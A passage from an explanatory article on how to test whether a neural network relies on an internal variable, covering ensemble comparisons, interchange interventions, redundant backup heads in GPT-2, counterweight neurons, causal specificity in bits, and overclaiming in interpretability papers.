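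Comparing response ensembles separates an effect from the scatter that amplification causes. Suppose we run the network from 1,000 random values of z₀, first with inputs that add up to 3 and then with inputs that add up to −3. The final values of z cover the whole range from 0 to 1 both times, but A is "positive" in every run of the first set and "negative" in every run of the second. The comparison therefore shows that the inputs affect A, even though z is chaotic.

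The same test gives a misleading result for B if the ensembles are badly chosen. Suppose z₀ begins 0.300 in one set and 0.700 in the other, with the later decimals random. B then answers "yes" and "no" equally often in both sets. The researcher can correctly conclude that the first three decimals don't matter, but not that z₀ doesn't, because the random decimals include the information B uses. If the researcher instead fixes the 22nd digit within each set and randomises all the others, the two sets separate perfectly.

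With a real network, the researcher has to decide which differences to treat as irrelevant before building the ensembles. This choice is harmless for rounding errors, but it is a substantive assumption when the ensemble varies a prompt's wording or the other inputs.

### A change predicted in advance

The most demanding test starts from a hypothesis about how the network uses a variable. The hypothesis must predict the new output, not just that the output will change. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formalises this with *interchange interventions*. The researcher patches a variable in the network, makes the matching swap in the hypothesised algorithm and compares the two outputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores a hypothesis by its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

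One hypothesis about B is that its answer is the 22nd digit of z₀. If so, swapping in that digit from another run should produce the other run's answer, and it always does. The rival hypothesis is that B outputs whether z₀ is above one half, in which case swapping the first digit should produce the other run's answer. That swap has no effect on B's answer, so the prediction is right only half the time, by chance.

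A high score means little if the researcher can define the variable in any way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some mapping aligns the two perfectly. One assumption is that every input leaves the network in a different state. A complicated enough mapping can then, in effect, recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer and select a state that produces it. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and still reached 100% accuracy.

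Allowing only linear mappings prevents this but misses information that the network stores in other ways. In B, the relevant digit at the last step is whether z is above one half, but at the first step it is a function of z₀ that switches value millions of times. A researcher who allows mappings of that complexity could find almost anything in z₀. It therefore makes sense to look for the variable where a simple mapping suffices, fix the mapping before the final test, and try the same search on an untrained network.

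### When removing a used variable has no effect

All five tests can miss a variable that has a substitute. Suppose the network keeps three copies of m, and A takes a majority vote of their signs. Replacing one copy never changes the decision, because the other two still form a majority. Replacing two copies with values from a single other run changes half of the decisions.

Something similar happens in the language model GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, help to write the correct name and are called name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss.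 Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues proved that no score based on a single head in the intact model can reliably find such backups. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed, which is none. The difference appears only after the main heads are gone, so they rank each head by

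growth = (effect of removing it once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. As a control, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal best matched the name movers' in damage, depth and change in the output. When they removed one of those sets instead of the name movers, the method did no better than chance at finding the backups. The main limitation is that the researcher must already know which heads to remove.

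The backups may not be dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many parts that seem to step in after a removal were working against the removed part all along. They gave four language models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the true-or-false signal. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved them gradually from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement. The contribution of a later unit to the model's answer roughly followed a straight line:

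E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The "own" term is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on these neurons, and γ is the slope. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 it was negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the signal. Weakening the signal also weakens that opposition, which looks like a repair if the only measurements are before and after a deletion.

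Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the responses at three values of λ, and the lines predicted the responses at two values in between fairly well. Beyond λ = −1, outside the natural range, the responses levelled off. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. A counterweight responds from the start, whereas a dormant backup would do nothing until the main heads had lost much of their signal. A single deletion can't distinguish them because both would respond to it. Either way, deleting only the main part underestimates how much the model relies on it.

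Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares redundancy to two children who throw rocks at the same bottle. If one rock arrives first, the other is a backup, and a researcher can find it by removing the first and looking again. If they arrive together, removing either one changes nothing, so the researcher has no obvious place to start. Mueller recommends testing sets of components and switching on components that are normally off. Switching one on works for the rocks, since one rock breaks the bottle when nobody else throws, but it fails for the majority vote, where changing one copy in either direction has no effect.

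Replacing the inputs avoids the problem in this network, because all three copies of m come from the same 21 numbers, but it doesn't help when the inputs themselves are redundant. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind of redundancy in large language models. The effects of different causes in those models usually add together, so each cause has a measurable effect of its own.

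### Causal specificity in bits

The difference between A and B fits what philosophers of biology call causal specificity. A cause is *specific* if it gives fine control over its effect, as a dimmer does over a lamp's brightness and an on-off switch does not. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* sets out Woodward's 2010 definition, which is roughly that the cause and the effect each have many possible states, most states of the cause each lead to only one state of the effect, and few states of the cause lead to the same one.

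Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this into a quantity:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The hat means the experimenter sets the cause C instead of observing it. The formula measures how much setting C reduces uncertainty about the effect E.

Each readout's two possible decisions are equally likely, so H(E) is 1 bit. Setting z₀ exactly removes all the uncertainty about B and none about A, so its specificity is 1 bit for B and 0 bits for A. Setting one input has a specificity of 0.02 bits for A. If the researcher can set z₀ only to three decimals, its specificity for B is practically zero too. The measure therefore depends on how precisely the researcher can set the cause.

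The result also depends on which values the experimenter chooses. Griffiths and colleagues showed that specificity isn't well defined without a probability for each state of the cause. Weber discusses their example of a fruit fly gene whose RNA the cell can cut and join in 38,016 ways. Among the neurons of one fly, the cutting and joining has a specificity of 15.2 bits for the resulting protein. The DNA has none, because all the neurons have the same DNA.

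Weber objects that results based on actual variation change too much from one population to another. Counting every physically possible intervention is no better, since that includes absurd ones. Weber prefers interventions that are reasonably likely to happen naturally and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. For networks, this is a good argument for replacing a variable with its value from another run. Setting m to 0 fails the condition that the intervention be reasonably likely to happen naturally.

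In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat points out that "specificity" covers at least two concepts and that most measures capture only one, leaving out how closely cause and effect match one to one. The first 22 digits of z₀ contain 22 bits, but B uses only the 22nd, so that digit alone matches B's answer far more closely than z₀ does, although both have a specificity of 1 bit.

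Like the tests, specificity misses redundancy. Setting one of the three copies of m gives no information about the majority vote, and neither does setting a single bit of a parity check. The researcher therefore has to set variables jointly here too.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

Researchers who write that a network "depends on" a variable may be making any of four claims, and each needs different tests.

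| Claim | Evidence needed | z₀ in readout A | z₀ in readout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output responds to the variable | A repeatable response to a perturbation of a stated size | True of the score, false of the decision | True |
| It responds more than to controls | A matched control, several perturbation sizes, and ensembles where runs vary | True of the score, false of the decision | True for the 22nd digit, false for "large or small" |
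| Performance depends on the variable | Replacement with values from the data, singly and in groups, with the loss measured | False | True |
| The network uses its content in a stated way | A correct prediction of the new output, using natural values and a simple mapping fixed in advance | False | True for "reports the 22nd digit" |

The first claim is only about influence. The second rules out general sensitivity as the explanation, but a variable can pass that test and still be useless for the task, as A's score shows. The third and fourth claims are about functional reliance.

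Papers often make stronger claims than their tests support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of 50 papers on the internals of models, in which roughly half of 186 claims could be read as going beyond the evidence. In a typical case, researchers change some components, see the behaviour change and call those components "the" circuit for it. Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording as much as faulty reasoning.

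They also distinguish the average effect of an intervention from what would have happened on one particular input, which they consider much harder to establish. Rerunning a deterministic network exactly removes part of that difficulty, but it remains unclear what else to hold fixed. In the majority vote, changing one copy of m makes no difference while the other two keep their values, but that copy decides the outcome if the other two disagree.

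The claims don't have to be established in order. A's performance depends completely on m, although small changes in m don't affect its decision.
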